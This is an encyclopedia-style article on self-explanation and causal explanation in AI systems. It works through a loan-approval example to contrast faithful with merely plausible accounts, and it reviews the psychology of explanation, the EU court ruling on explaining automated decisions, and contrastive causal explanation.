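# Self-explanation and causal explanation in AI systems

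## What counts as an explanation of a system's behaviour

In artificial intelligence, a self-explanation is a system's account of its own behaviour. Examples include a medical program naming the rules behind its diagnosis and a chatbot answering a question, then writing out why it chose that answer. People want such accounts to help them decide whether to rely on an output or contest it. The account must therefore identify what actually produced the behaviour, but software can produce convincing text about its own workings that has little to do with them. Researchers therefore study both how to get systems to explain themselves and how to distinguish causal explanations from those that are only convincing.

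Suppose a lender uses a program that approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 40,000 and her debt is at most 15,000, or if she has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if she cannot. The program refuses an applicant with an income of 35,000, a debt of 20,000 and no guarantor, and she asks why.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question takes a fact for granted, here the refusal, and the answer gives its causes. Miller borrows from the philosopher David Lewis the idea that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The full history of the refusal would include how the lender settled on 40,000 and who wrote the program, which the applicant doesn't want to know. Usually she has in mind the outcome she expected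 instead, which philosophers call the foil, and wants to know why she was refused rather than approved.

Miller distinguishes three senses of "explanation": the mental process of finding causes and choosing among them, the statement that results, and the social process of communicating it to someone. A program can do one well and another badly. If it prints every causal step for a layperson, Miller argues, it has identified the causes but left her to work out the explanation herself. He also distinguishes explanation from justification. "People with large debts default more often" may justify a lender's debt limit, but it does not tell an applicant how the program reached its decision about her.

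### Two senses of self-explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) calls a system self-explainable only when the system that explains and the system that needs explaining are the same. In the paper's running example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart coffee machine and gives up. His smart-home app later tells him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. This is an explanation but not a self-explanation, because the app explained the machine. It would be a self-explanation if the machine had shown the same message on its own display.

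Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, draw the boundary more loosely. They define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime, and they allow an added outside component to produce the explanations, because it then becomes part of a larger system. Bob's app might qualify. The looser boundary is more practical, since engineers assemble most real systems from parts. But it makes it more important to ask whether the component that writes the explanation has any access to the computation that made the decision.

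User self-explanation, by contrast, is the account of a system that users work out for themselves from examples, experiments or hints. The applicant would be doing this if she typed different incomes and debts into the lender's online calculator to find where the answer changed. The usage has roots in educational psychology, where Michelene Chi and colleagues wrote in 1989 about the self-explanations of students who learn from examples. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites that work and warns that experiments on AI explanation tacitly put the burden of self-explanation on the user. Researchers can then credit a display for understanding that participants reached on their own.

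In *Explaining Explanation, Part 4*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2018) propose that users try to fool a neural network and learn from its failures where its boundaries lie. The idea comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network go wrong.

The two senses get mixed up in practice. Beyer and colleagues had to exclude the word "education" from their literature search to keep out work on learning software. They also found papers that called a simplified stand-in for a complex model "self-explanatory" because people could understand it unaided, which applies the user's sense of the term to a system. In their view, a system has not explained anything if it only produces a heat map, which highlights the pixels most relevant to an image classifier's output. With a medical scan, an expert still has to work out how the highlighted area bears on the diagnosis. Of the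 105 studies they reviewed, 24 met their definition.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

Suppose the lender's program had printed "Your employment history is too short." The applicant would probably have believed it, since lenders do ask about employment history, but the program never reads that information. The message is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but not faithful, because it does not identify what caused the behaviour.

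Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations of language software, which sound right, from faithful ones, which reflect what the software did. They describe a system with a second component that writes explanations, trained on explanations that people supplied. This training favours plausible text but does not guarantee that the text reflects what the first component did. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse the two properties. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences can depend on whether it is faithful.

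A wrong output can also come with a faithful explanation, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. This combination is less familiar than the opposite one, but rather useful. If a clerk had mistyped the lender's income limit as 400,000, a faithful explanation would cite that figure and look absurd, and somebody would fix the program. A more plausible explanation would have hidden the fault. People may still be tempted to prefer the plausible one. Miller notes that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could work better than the true cause.

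Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. They rely instead on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers one such test, in which reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to slightly altered questions. The employment story fails this test because it would lead a reader to predict, wrongly, that an otherwise identical applicant with a longer employment record would get the loan. An explanation that names something which merely accompanies the real cause can still pass, as long as none of the altered questions changes one without the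 other.

Leue and colleagues would go further and define an explanation as information that is provably correct and measurably helps someone's understanding. That definition might suit a coffee machine whose engineers have a verified model of it. But nobody can prove that an account of a large neural network is correct, so the definition would leave almost no explanations to evaluate. It seems better to let "explanation" cover both good and bad accounts, and to ask whether each one is faithful.

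Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global one covers the whole system. For Beyer and colleagues, a global explanation gives a model's capabilities and limitations, while a local one gives the important features, at least one reason and the steps that led to the behaviour. The lender's full rule is a global explanation, and "The program refused you because you failed the income and debt tests and have no guarantor" is a local one. Neither replaces the other, because the applicant could read the rule and misapply it to her own figures, and an explanation of her refusal need not contain the exact limits.

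### The lending rule as a causal model

A faithful account makes a causal claim, which requires more than two things happening together. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) gives the example of a gun, whose bang and muzzle flare occur together because both depend on the firing, although neither depends on the other. One way to find this out is to suppress the flare and see that the bang still occurs. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside and observing what changes downstream.

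A structural causal model represents the dependences as variables and equations that specify how some variables determine others. Miller recommends that AI researchers use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's version, which separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values follow from the equations. The lending rule has three exogenous and three endogenous variables. Its last equation is the rule itself: decision = (income test AND debt test) OR guarantor.

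| Variable | What sets its value | The actual case | With income set to 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Outside the model | 35,000 | 45,000 |
| Debt | Outside the model | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Guarantor | Outside the model | No | No |
| Income test | Pass if income is at least 40,000 | Fail | Pass |
| Debt test | Pass if debt is at most 15,000 | Fail | Fail |
| Decision | Approve if both tests pass or there is a guarantor | Refuse | Refuse |

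The last column shows one intervention, which raises the income to 45,000 and leaves the debt and the guarantor unchanged. The income test now passes, the result of the debt test stays the same, and the program still refuses the loan. Looking through the lender's records for people who earn 45,000 would be different, because many of them may also have smaller debts, and so most of them may have got their loans.

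A counterfactual states what would have happened had something been different, for example that the lender would still have refused this applicant had she earned 45,000. Here the intervention settles the counterfactual, because the table holds everything the program uses. When unrecorded circumstances also affected the outcome, one must hold those fixed too, and they may be hard to recover. Miller ranks why-questions as the most demanding kind, because answering them requires undoing events that happened and simulating others that did not.

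The answer "your income is too low" would therefore be misleading. It is true, and the program did test her income, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that a pay rise would get her the loan. McDonnell describes a worse case with the same structure, in which a system rejects someone and cites a short employment contract, when it would have rejected the same person anyway because of their ethnicity. He proposes naming the alternative outcome and then stating what someone would have to change to reach it. Whether the low income still counts as an actual cause of the refusal, meaning a factor that brought about this particular outcome, depends on which formal definition one adopts.

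### From six variables to billions

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one internal point while it processes an input. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next fragment of text. It writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly.

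Formally, a neural network is also a structural causal model. Each activation is a variable, and the network's code and weights supply its equation. Researchers who have the network's files can read an activation, overwrite it and watch what changes downstream, which no one can do with a human loan officer. But the lending rule's variables have names, while a large language model's activations are unlabelled, and the model can have hundreds of billions of weights. An applicant can learn something from "the debt test failed" but not from a list of several thousand decimals, even if its causal role is known exactly.

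Asking a language model for its reasons gets around the missing labels because the model answers in ordinary words, but the answer may not be faithful to how the model produced its output. Herrewijnen and colleagues, following earlier work by Sarkar, argue that a model generates its explanation through the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it made that prediction. Their argument is based on the design of the models, and experiments could still show that models have some usable information about their own workings.

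### Where the subject came from

The first systems that could answer "why" were rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical system Mycin, which could list the chain of rules behind a conclusion. In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA called for proposals on machine learning that could explain itself. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributed the problem partly to AI's success, because the older programs left a readable trace of their inferences but coped badly with the real world, while the learned models that replaced them worked better but were more opaque. The traces had not been a full answer either, since a summary of a system's inner workings fell short of what users needed, as Gunning and Aha observe in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The programme began in May 2017 with eleven teams to build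 explainable systems and one to study the psychology of explanation. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, lists the psychology group's members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. Members of the group and their co-authors published the "Explaining Explanation" essays in 2017 and 2018. The second, *Explaining explanation, part 2* (Hoffman, Mueller and Klein, 2017), surveyed experiments on the many forms and purposes of causal reasoning, and the fourth proposed letting users spoof deep networks.

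## How people form and accept explanations

People mostly look for explanations when something surprises them, though sometimes they want to know how a thing works. The applicant in the lending example asks why she was refused because she expected to get the loan. If she had expected a refusal, she might not have asked.

*The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues) cites a story that the psychologists Foster and Keane used in 2015. Rebecca swims at the beach, dries herself and notices that her skin has turned red or, in another version, turquoise. Sunburn readily explains the red skin, but the turquoise has no obvious explanation. Foster and Keane see surprise as a person's estimate of how much work an explanation will take.

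The first explanation people consider usually comes from memory. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (2020) draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's idea of abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A surprise reminds people of something they know that seems relevant, and their questions start from there. If the applicant has a friend whom another lender turned down for changing jobs too often, she may well suspect her own employment history first, even though the program never reads it.

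Timing alone can suggest a cause. Thorstad and Wolff (2016) had participants ride a lift with a man who moved his hands apart whenever the doors began to close. An accomplice outside pressed the button each time, so the doors reopened. When asked afterwards whether anything had happened in the lift, participants credited the man in most of their explanations. They were less sure of this after thinking about it, but few seem to have considered the button.

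For anything more complicated, people build a story. In Klein and colleagues' model, they imagine a sequence of states and consider whether the causes they know of would lead from each state to the next. Where a step seems implausible, they look for more information, make an assumption, or find a reason to disregard the fact that doesn't fit. If this takes too much effort, they drop the story and try another. They stop when every step seems plausible enough, since they could always ask another "why".

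In 1988 the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane preparing to attack. Some of the data conflicted with each explanation. The conflicts with the airliner explanation took more effort to explain away, so he rejected it, and his crew shot down the plane, which was an Iranian airliner. The model is closer to a hypothesis than a finding because a single reviewer, the paper's senior author, derived it from 23 published accounts by imagining himself in the protagonist's place. If it is even roughly right, people stop looking for an explanation once they have a plausible one, whether or not it is faithful.

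### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also poor judges of how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and had them rate how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and read an expert's explanation.

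Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to write an explanation, and fell again after a test question. After reading an expert's explanation, they judged that their initial understanding had been shallow. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is larger for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain it.

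One likely source of the illusion of understanding is the phrase "how it works". *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that it can mean either how to operate a device or how its parts produce its behaviour, and that people may mistake knowing the first for knowing the second. Someone who gets good answers from a chatbot every day could easily make this mistake. People may also mistake what they can look up for what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI make looking things up easier.

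A second rating might also be lower for more ordinary reasons. People often give higher ratings the first time, whatever happens in between, and they can take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too generous. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) report three preregistered experiments relevant to this. In the first, 240 people rated six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell by about 0.3 standard deviations (estimated from the reported test statistic) for the device they had explained, but they also fell for devices they had not explained.

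The second and third experiments, with 327 and 264 people, added a comparison group that explained nothing. Explaining still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. For example, after struggling to explain how a zip works, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. The groups ended up uneven in size, which suggests that some people quit when asked to explain something. Meyers and colleagues reply that if quitting had produced the effect, one would expect it to be larger in the experiment where more people seem to have quit, but it was smaller.

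Failing to explain something seems to make people more modest in general, which is useful, but it does not mean they have found what specifically they misunderstood. The usual interpretation of the illusion, that explaining a zip exposes the gaps in what one knows about zips, therefore now looks incomplete.

### What people learn by explaining

Explaining something to oneself can also improve understanding. In 1989, Chi and colleagues found that students who were good at physics problems explained worked examples to themselves more than weaker students did. This did not show whether explaining helped or good students simply do more of it. So in 1994 Chi and colleagues had 14 eighth-grade students explain a text about the human circulatory system to themselves as they read, while 10 others read it twice. The students who explained did better on a later test, although their explanations were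 often wrong.

Chi and colleagues suggest that even a wrong explanation can help, because putting a mistaken assumption into words makes it easier to notice and repair. Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, suggests that explaining may have benefits of its own, which a user who only reads an explanation on a screen would miss. Twenty-four students is a small sample, but researchers have since found the benefit in many other settings, including among undergraduates learning to divide fractions.

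Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes later experiments on what explaining does, in which participants studied eight cartoon robots, four called "glorps" and four called "drents". Foot shape correctly sorted all eight, but it was harder to notice than body shape, which sorted six. Participants asked to explain why each robot belonged to its category were more likely to discover the rule about feet than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied freely.

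In another experiment, the researchers removed the good rule, so that some participants could classify everything correctly only by memorising the quirks of individual items. In this condition, the explainers were slower and made more errors than the control group, apparently because they kept looking for a broad rule that did not exist. This is a problem for users who try to explain AI systems to themselves. The lender's decisions follow a rule, so explaining each one to herself should help a user find it. But a neural network's errors may follow no rule that a person could state, and trying to explain them could then make her worse at predicting them.

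### Simple causes and many causes

People tend to prefer explanations with few causes, just as they prefer broad rules. In a 2007 experiment, Lombrozo asked participants to explain a patient's symptoms with either one disease or two independent diseases, and gave them information about how common each disease was. When the two explanations were equally likely, most people chose the single disease. A majority found the two-disease explanation more satisfying only when it was ten times as likely. People who chose the single disease when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how often they had seen it earlier in the task, especially if they had chosen an explanation before the memory test.

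People do not always prefer simpler explanations. When adults did a version of the task designed for children, with clearer numbers and mechanisms, they showed no such preference. Lombrozo concludes that people rely on simplicity when they have no better way to judge what is probable. Users of an opaque AI system are usually in that position.

People also seem to prefer explanations with few unexplained causes, regardless of how many other causes follow from them. Suppose a patient has lost weight and feels tired. Poor appetite and insomnia could explain this, but both would be unexplained. Depression could also have caused the poor appetite and insomnia, which makes three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained. In experiments with this structure, people favoured the second kind of explanation more often than its probability warranted.

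Lim (2018), in *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations*, contrasts Lombrozo's result with that of Zemla and colleagues (2017), who found that people preferred complex explanations. Zemla and colleagues took 24 explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and had 235 people rate one each. Explanations with more separate causes tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.64. In a second experiment, the researchers used six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. For each question, they wrote two explanations with different mechanisms and joined them to make a third. Of 90 participants, 75 gave the joined explanations higher ratings on average. However, the joined explanations were also longer, and other research has found that people prefer longer explanations, so the extra mechanisms may not fully explain the higher ratings.

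The conflict remains even under a more careful definition of simplicity. Zemla and colleagues counted the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained, and Lombrozo's participants preferred explanations with fewer causes of this kind.

The difference in tasks is a more promising answer. Lombrozo's participants had to work out which diseases a patient had. Either one disease or two could produce all the symptoms, so a second disease only made the explanation less probable. Zemla's participants judged explanations they were given, and additional causes made the outcome seem inevitable. They do not appear to have asked whether the causes were real. One explanation about China cited a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

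Lim proposes instead that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and complicated ones for complicated events. Zemla's results partly support this, since participants said before reading that a good answer should include several mechanisms. But they also gave high ratings to explanations with more mechanisms than they had asked for, which Lim's proposal alone would not predict.

If the difference in tasks is what matters, a designer has to guard against two opposite errors. The applicant working alone may settle on her low income as the explanation and never consider her debt. If she instead reads an explanation from the lender that lists five factors, three of them irrelevant, she might think better of it for including the extra factors.

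### People misreport their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often explain their own behaviour no better than they explain things outside themselves, even though they were there when they decided.

In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly. In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorising them doubled the share of such answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever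 cited the word pairs, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe what causes such responses but infer it from a theory, often one shared by those around them, about what would plausibly produce them. In a supporting study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants judged a job applicant and reported how much each fact about her had influenced them. Their reports were very similar to the guesses of people who had never judged the applicant, and for most of her qualities neither set of answers matched the actual influences.

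The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that shoppers who examine the pairs in order, and prefer the latest unless it seems worse, will often end up with the last one. Shoppers who said the last pair seemed better would then be fairly reporting their comparison, and position would have affected their choice only by setting the order in which they compared the pairs. Nisbett and Wilson also did not show that people are always wrong about themselves. Shared theories about why people act are often correct, and someone who says she took an umbrella because it was raining is probably right.

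These people were sincere, but their plausible accounts left out a cause and so were not faithful. The finding complicates research on explanations, because users who report that an explanation changed their minds may also be wrong.

### Explaining as an exchange

Miller noted that explaining something to another person is also a social process. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) recounts the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that explanation follows the rules of cooperative conversation. An answer should be true, relevant to the question, clear, and long enough but no longer, and it should focus on causes the listener does not already know.

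Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, studied how people form explanations outside the laboratory. They gathered 73 cases of explaining from books, magazines, newspapers and social media, focusing particularly on complex systems and technologies, and derived two models. The local model covers explanations of why a device did something surprising, and the global model covers explanations of how a device works.

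In the local model, the explainer has to diagnose the learner as well as the device. The learner's surprise means she expected something else. The explainer works out which belief led to that expectation, offers information that should correct the belief, and checks whether she is satisfied. If she is still puzzled, the explainer may have picked the wrong belief and has to try again. The aim is to repair her mental model, her working picture of how the system behaves and where it fails. Klein had similarly argued that instructors should look for flaws in a learner's existing mental model, which she may need to unlearn, as well as gaps in her knowledge.

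The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, one of the cases in the collection, shows why a flaw in someone's understanding differs from a gap in it. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, along with the protections that normally prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the nose is too high and the aircraft too slow. On Klein and colleagues' reading, which others dispute, the pilot at the controls still believed that the aircraft could not stall, and he kept climbing. The stall warning then stopped because the system ignored very low speeds, and it came back when his colleague correctly lowered the nose. The crew already knew that the alarm detects stalls, so telling them this would have filled no gap. They needed to hear that the protections were off and that the aircraft could be stalled even when the alarm was silent.

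Tenenbaum and his co-authors turned the same idea into a computational model. To answer a "why" question, it estimates the questioner's current mental model and chooses the change to it that would be most useful to the questioner later. They report that the model reproduces human explanations of plans in a wide range of scenarios.

Klein and colleagues took the 73 cases from what they could find, with no selection criteria set in advance. The cases are also limited as evidence about exchanges between explainers and their audiences, because they are written accounts, and a writer has to guess what puzzles readers without seeing their reactions. The cases are therefore better evidence about how explainers choose their material than about how they discover that an explanation has failed.

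### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Learners' satisfaction often does not match their understanding, so checking whether they are satisfied can be unreliable. Lombrozo describes experiments in which people judged good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant neuroscience added. Non-experts could usually tell good from bad, but the neuroscience made the bad explanations seem less bad. Irrelevant mathematics had a similar effect on ratings of research summaries. Laypeople seem to assume that jargon fills the gaps in an explanation, and they rate poor explanations with jargon less generously if they have first tried to write an explanation themselves.

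People also rate well-written explanations more highly. In the Reddit study, an explanation's rating correlated almost as strongly with how articulate it was (0.79) as with how well its parts fitted together (0.82). The correlation with how well it fitted what readers already knew was weaker (0.47). People have some reason to rely on such cues because, as Lombrozo notes, jargon is often a sign of expertise and longer explanations usually contain more. But a language model writes fluently whether or not its account of itself is true, so these cues are less useful for judging that account.

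Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) provided the best-known demonstration that people can accept an empty reason. An experimenter asked people about to use a photocopier whether she could go first. When she had five pages and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent agreed, about as many as when she said she was in a rush (94 per cent). When she had twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed whether she gave the empty reason or none, and 42 per cent agreed when she said she was in a rush.

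This experiment does not prove that the word "because" is enough to get people to comply, though it is often cited as proof. Each of the groups that heard the small request had only 15 or 16 people, so the jump from 60 to 93 per cent amounts to five people. In a partial replication published in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that compliance depended on the reason. People were less willing to give way when the reason was within the requester's control, for instance when she simply did not want to wait, which suggests that they were listening. An empty reason may well get people to agree to a small request, but the evidence does not support more than that. Agreeing to a request is also different from thinking one has understood something.

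### What a designer should do

A designer should make explanations available when users are surprised. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, report that explanations in a simulated diagnosis system affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Because software will not always know when a user is surprised, it should also let users ask for an explanation, which can be as simple as a button marked "Why?"

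The system should then ask what the user expected. If the applicant thinks the program refused her because she changed jobs, she may read a correct list of failed tests and still blame her job history as well. If the lender asks her what she thinks happened, it can tell her that the program didn't use her job history. The explanation should include every cause in the program's actual rule, whatever readers prefer. In her case, it should give both her income and her debt, without adding other causes to look thorough.

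When designers rely on users' self-explanation, the choice of material matters. Mueller and colleagues warn that randomly chosen examples may not help, and recommend letting people see a system fail as well as succeed so that they learn its limits. Users also need to find out when their explanations are wrong. If the system has no pattern that a person could learn, it is better to tell users so than to leave them looking for one.

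A designer who wants to know whether an explanation worked should ask users to do something with it, such as predict a decision. If the applicant predicts that a pay rise alone would get her the loan, she has misunderstood, however satisfied she says she is. Making the prediction and then seeing the right answer may also teach her more than rereading the explanation.

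## Settling the question and the kind of causal account it needs

Several people might ask why the lender's program refused the applicant. She may want to know how to get the loan, or whether she has grounds to complain. A loan officer may be deciding whether to overrule the program, and an engineer may be checking it for bugs. A regulator may want to know who is responsible for an unlawful refusal. The refusal has the same causes whoever asks, but each person needs to hear about different ones.

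Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, base a formal theory of causal explanation on how conversation works. They adopt the idea that explaining means asking and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Any decision raises many such questions, and the purpose of the explanation determines which are worth answering.

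### What the explanation is for

Predicting a system takes general information about which inputs matter, where the thresholds lie and how the inputs combine. A broker who advises many borrowers would want the lender's whole rule and have little use for one applicant's history. People also rely heavily on whatever cause an explanation cites. Lombrozo, in *The structure and function of explanations*, describes experiments by the psychologist Rehder on invented categories, such as a species of ant. Participants learned that one ant had a new property and judged whether another ant would have it too. Without an explanation, they went by how similar the two ants were. If they had read that a particular feature caused the property, they almost ignored overall similarity and looked for that feature. An explanation that cites the wrong input could therefore leave a user worse at predicting than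 no explanation would.

An engineer repairing the program needs a cause that she can change. "The applicant's income was below the limit" does not help her if the limit is wrong. She has to find the part of the program that contains the mistake and know what else depends on it, since a fix could change correct decisions. In *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, Lombrozo argues that explanations are valuable largely because they help people predict and control what happens next. She quotes the psychologist Fritz Heider, who wrote that if he found sand on his desk, he would look for the reason, because otherwise he could not expect to control it.

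A loan officer deciding whether to rely on one refusal needs to know whether the program handles the causes of that refusal well. If the refusal was based on a debt figure, it matters that the figure is six months old and that the applicant has since repaid part of the debt. But Mueller and colleagues quote a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who knew why a decision aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. So the loan officer should probably also hear how often such errors occur.

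To assign responsibility, an investigator has to look further back than the program, to who chose the limits, what they knew and who could have caught a mistake. The applicant had no interest in this part of the causal history, but it may be nearly all a regulator cares about. Blame also depends on what people ought to have done, so knowing the causes is not enough to assign it.

One person can have several purposes at once. Mueller and colleagues list ten questions that lead users to seek an explanation, ranging from how to use the system to why it didn't do something else. They point out that a complete explanation would have to answer all ten, but a user may care about only one or two.

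### What EU law requires for contesting a decision

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs facts about her own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what she can demand when a machine alone has made a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on her.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in calculating her score. But the score it disclosed showed very good credit, so this statement could hardly explain the refusal.

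An expert advising the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the information.

The Court of Justice took a less technical view. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse the company from explaining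 it. The Court added that, for credit profiling, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" rule out an account that is plausible but unfaithful. If the real assessment did differ from the one CK received, the company must explain how it arrived at the real one. It also can't withhold everything by pleading trade secrets, but must give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The Court found that EU law precludes an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

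The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to asking for a counterfactual, which will often be the most useful explanation but will not always be enough to contest a decision. For example, "You would have got the loan with a guarantor" could be true without helping an applicant discover that the lender had recorded her debts wrongly. She needs the figures themselves for that, and the Court noted that a separate part of the same article already lets people check that their data are correct. The Court also did not specify which variations a company should report, so a lender might well choose the least embarrassing one.

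### Why this and not that

Which variation to report depends on the contrast case, or foil, that Miller finds implicit in people's why-questions. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed in 1990 that a contrastive explanation of why one case turned out differently from another must include a cause of the first outcome that has no counterpart in the history of the second.

Suppose the applicant has two contrast cases in mind. A colleague with the same income and debt got the loan, and the applicant herself got one a year ago.

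| Case | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant now | 35,000 | 20,000 | No | Refuse |
| Her colleague | 35,000 | 20,000 | Yes | Approve |
| The applicant last year | 42,000 | 12,000 | No | Approve |

If she asks why the program refused her and not her colleague, the answer is that her colleague has a guarantor. Income and debt don't explain the difference because they are the same for both applicants. If she asks why the program refused her this year and not last year, the answer is that her income has fallen and her debt has grown, and either change would have been enough for a refusal. The lack of a guarantor doesn't explain this change in outcome, because she didn't have one last year either. Both answers are faithful, even though they have no cause in common.

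Hilton (1991) makes the same point with a historical case. The United States would not have dropped the atomic bomb on Japan if the two countries had not been at war. But they would have been at war whether or not the United States dropped the bomb, so the war does not explain why it did so rather than holding back.

Mueller and colleagues observe that answering a contrastive question is simpler than giving a full causal analysis. But people often leave the contrast unstated, so the explainer has to guess it and may guess wrong. If the applicant is thinking of last year, the program's reply that she has no guarantor will confuse her. Also, not every difference between two cases is a cause, and telling which differences meet Lipton's condition requires an intervention or a more formal test.

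### Single causes, conditions, lists and stories

Once the contrast is settled, the explainer must still decide how much of the causal structure to show. In *Naturalistic investigations and models of reasoning about complex indeterminate causation*, Hoffman, Klein and Miller (2011) studied how people interpret the causal reasoning in newspaper articles. They found new patterns of reasoning and concluded that theories of causation contain some "myths" that do not fit these findings well. Hoffman and colleagues wrote their 2017 survey partly to make developers of explanatory systems aware of this variety in causal reasoning.

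Klein and Hoffman distinguish explanations that give a single cause, those that list several, and those that relate several causes to one another. Klein, Rasmussen and colleagues (2014), in *Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events*, found that students' preferences among these forms depended on the context and the audience.

An explanation that names a single cause is quick to grasp and often indicates where to act, but it implies that nothing else mattered. A list of causes corrects that but doesn't show how they combine. "Low income, high debt, no guarantor" is a correct list for the applicant, but she could not tell from it that a guarantor alone would get her the loan while a pay rise alone would not.

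A causal account often takes the form of a story. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that a story linking facts causally may be the better explanation for some readers, even if it is not the most accurate description of how a model works. The loss of accuracy is easier to accept for someone who wants a general idea of the system than for someone about to contest its decision.

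Explanations also leave out much that was necessary for the outcome. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, give the example of a plane that crashes because a component malfunctions. The crash also required gravity, which has the same relation to it as the faulty component in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Yet people call the component the cause and gravity merely an enabling condition.

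People rarely cite gravity as the cause of a plane crash, largely because gravity also acts on planes that land safely. A background condition can therefore become the cause when the comparison changes. Suppose one lender rejects a loan applicant and another accepts her on the same figures. If she asks why the first lender didn't accept her too, the cause is that lender's limits, and her income and debt are background conditions.

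### Klein's causal landscape

Some events have so many causes that neither a list nor a simple story is much use. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters. Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2002) uses a single diagram to map dozens of interconnected factors behind the incident. Such a diagram may be accurate, but a reader who wants to prevent the next accident would not know where to begin.

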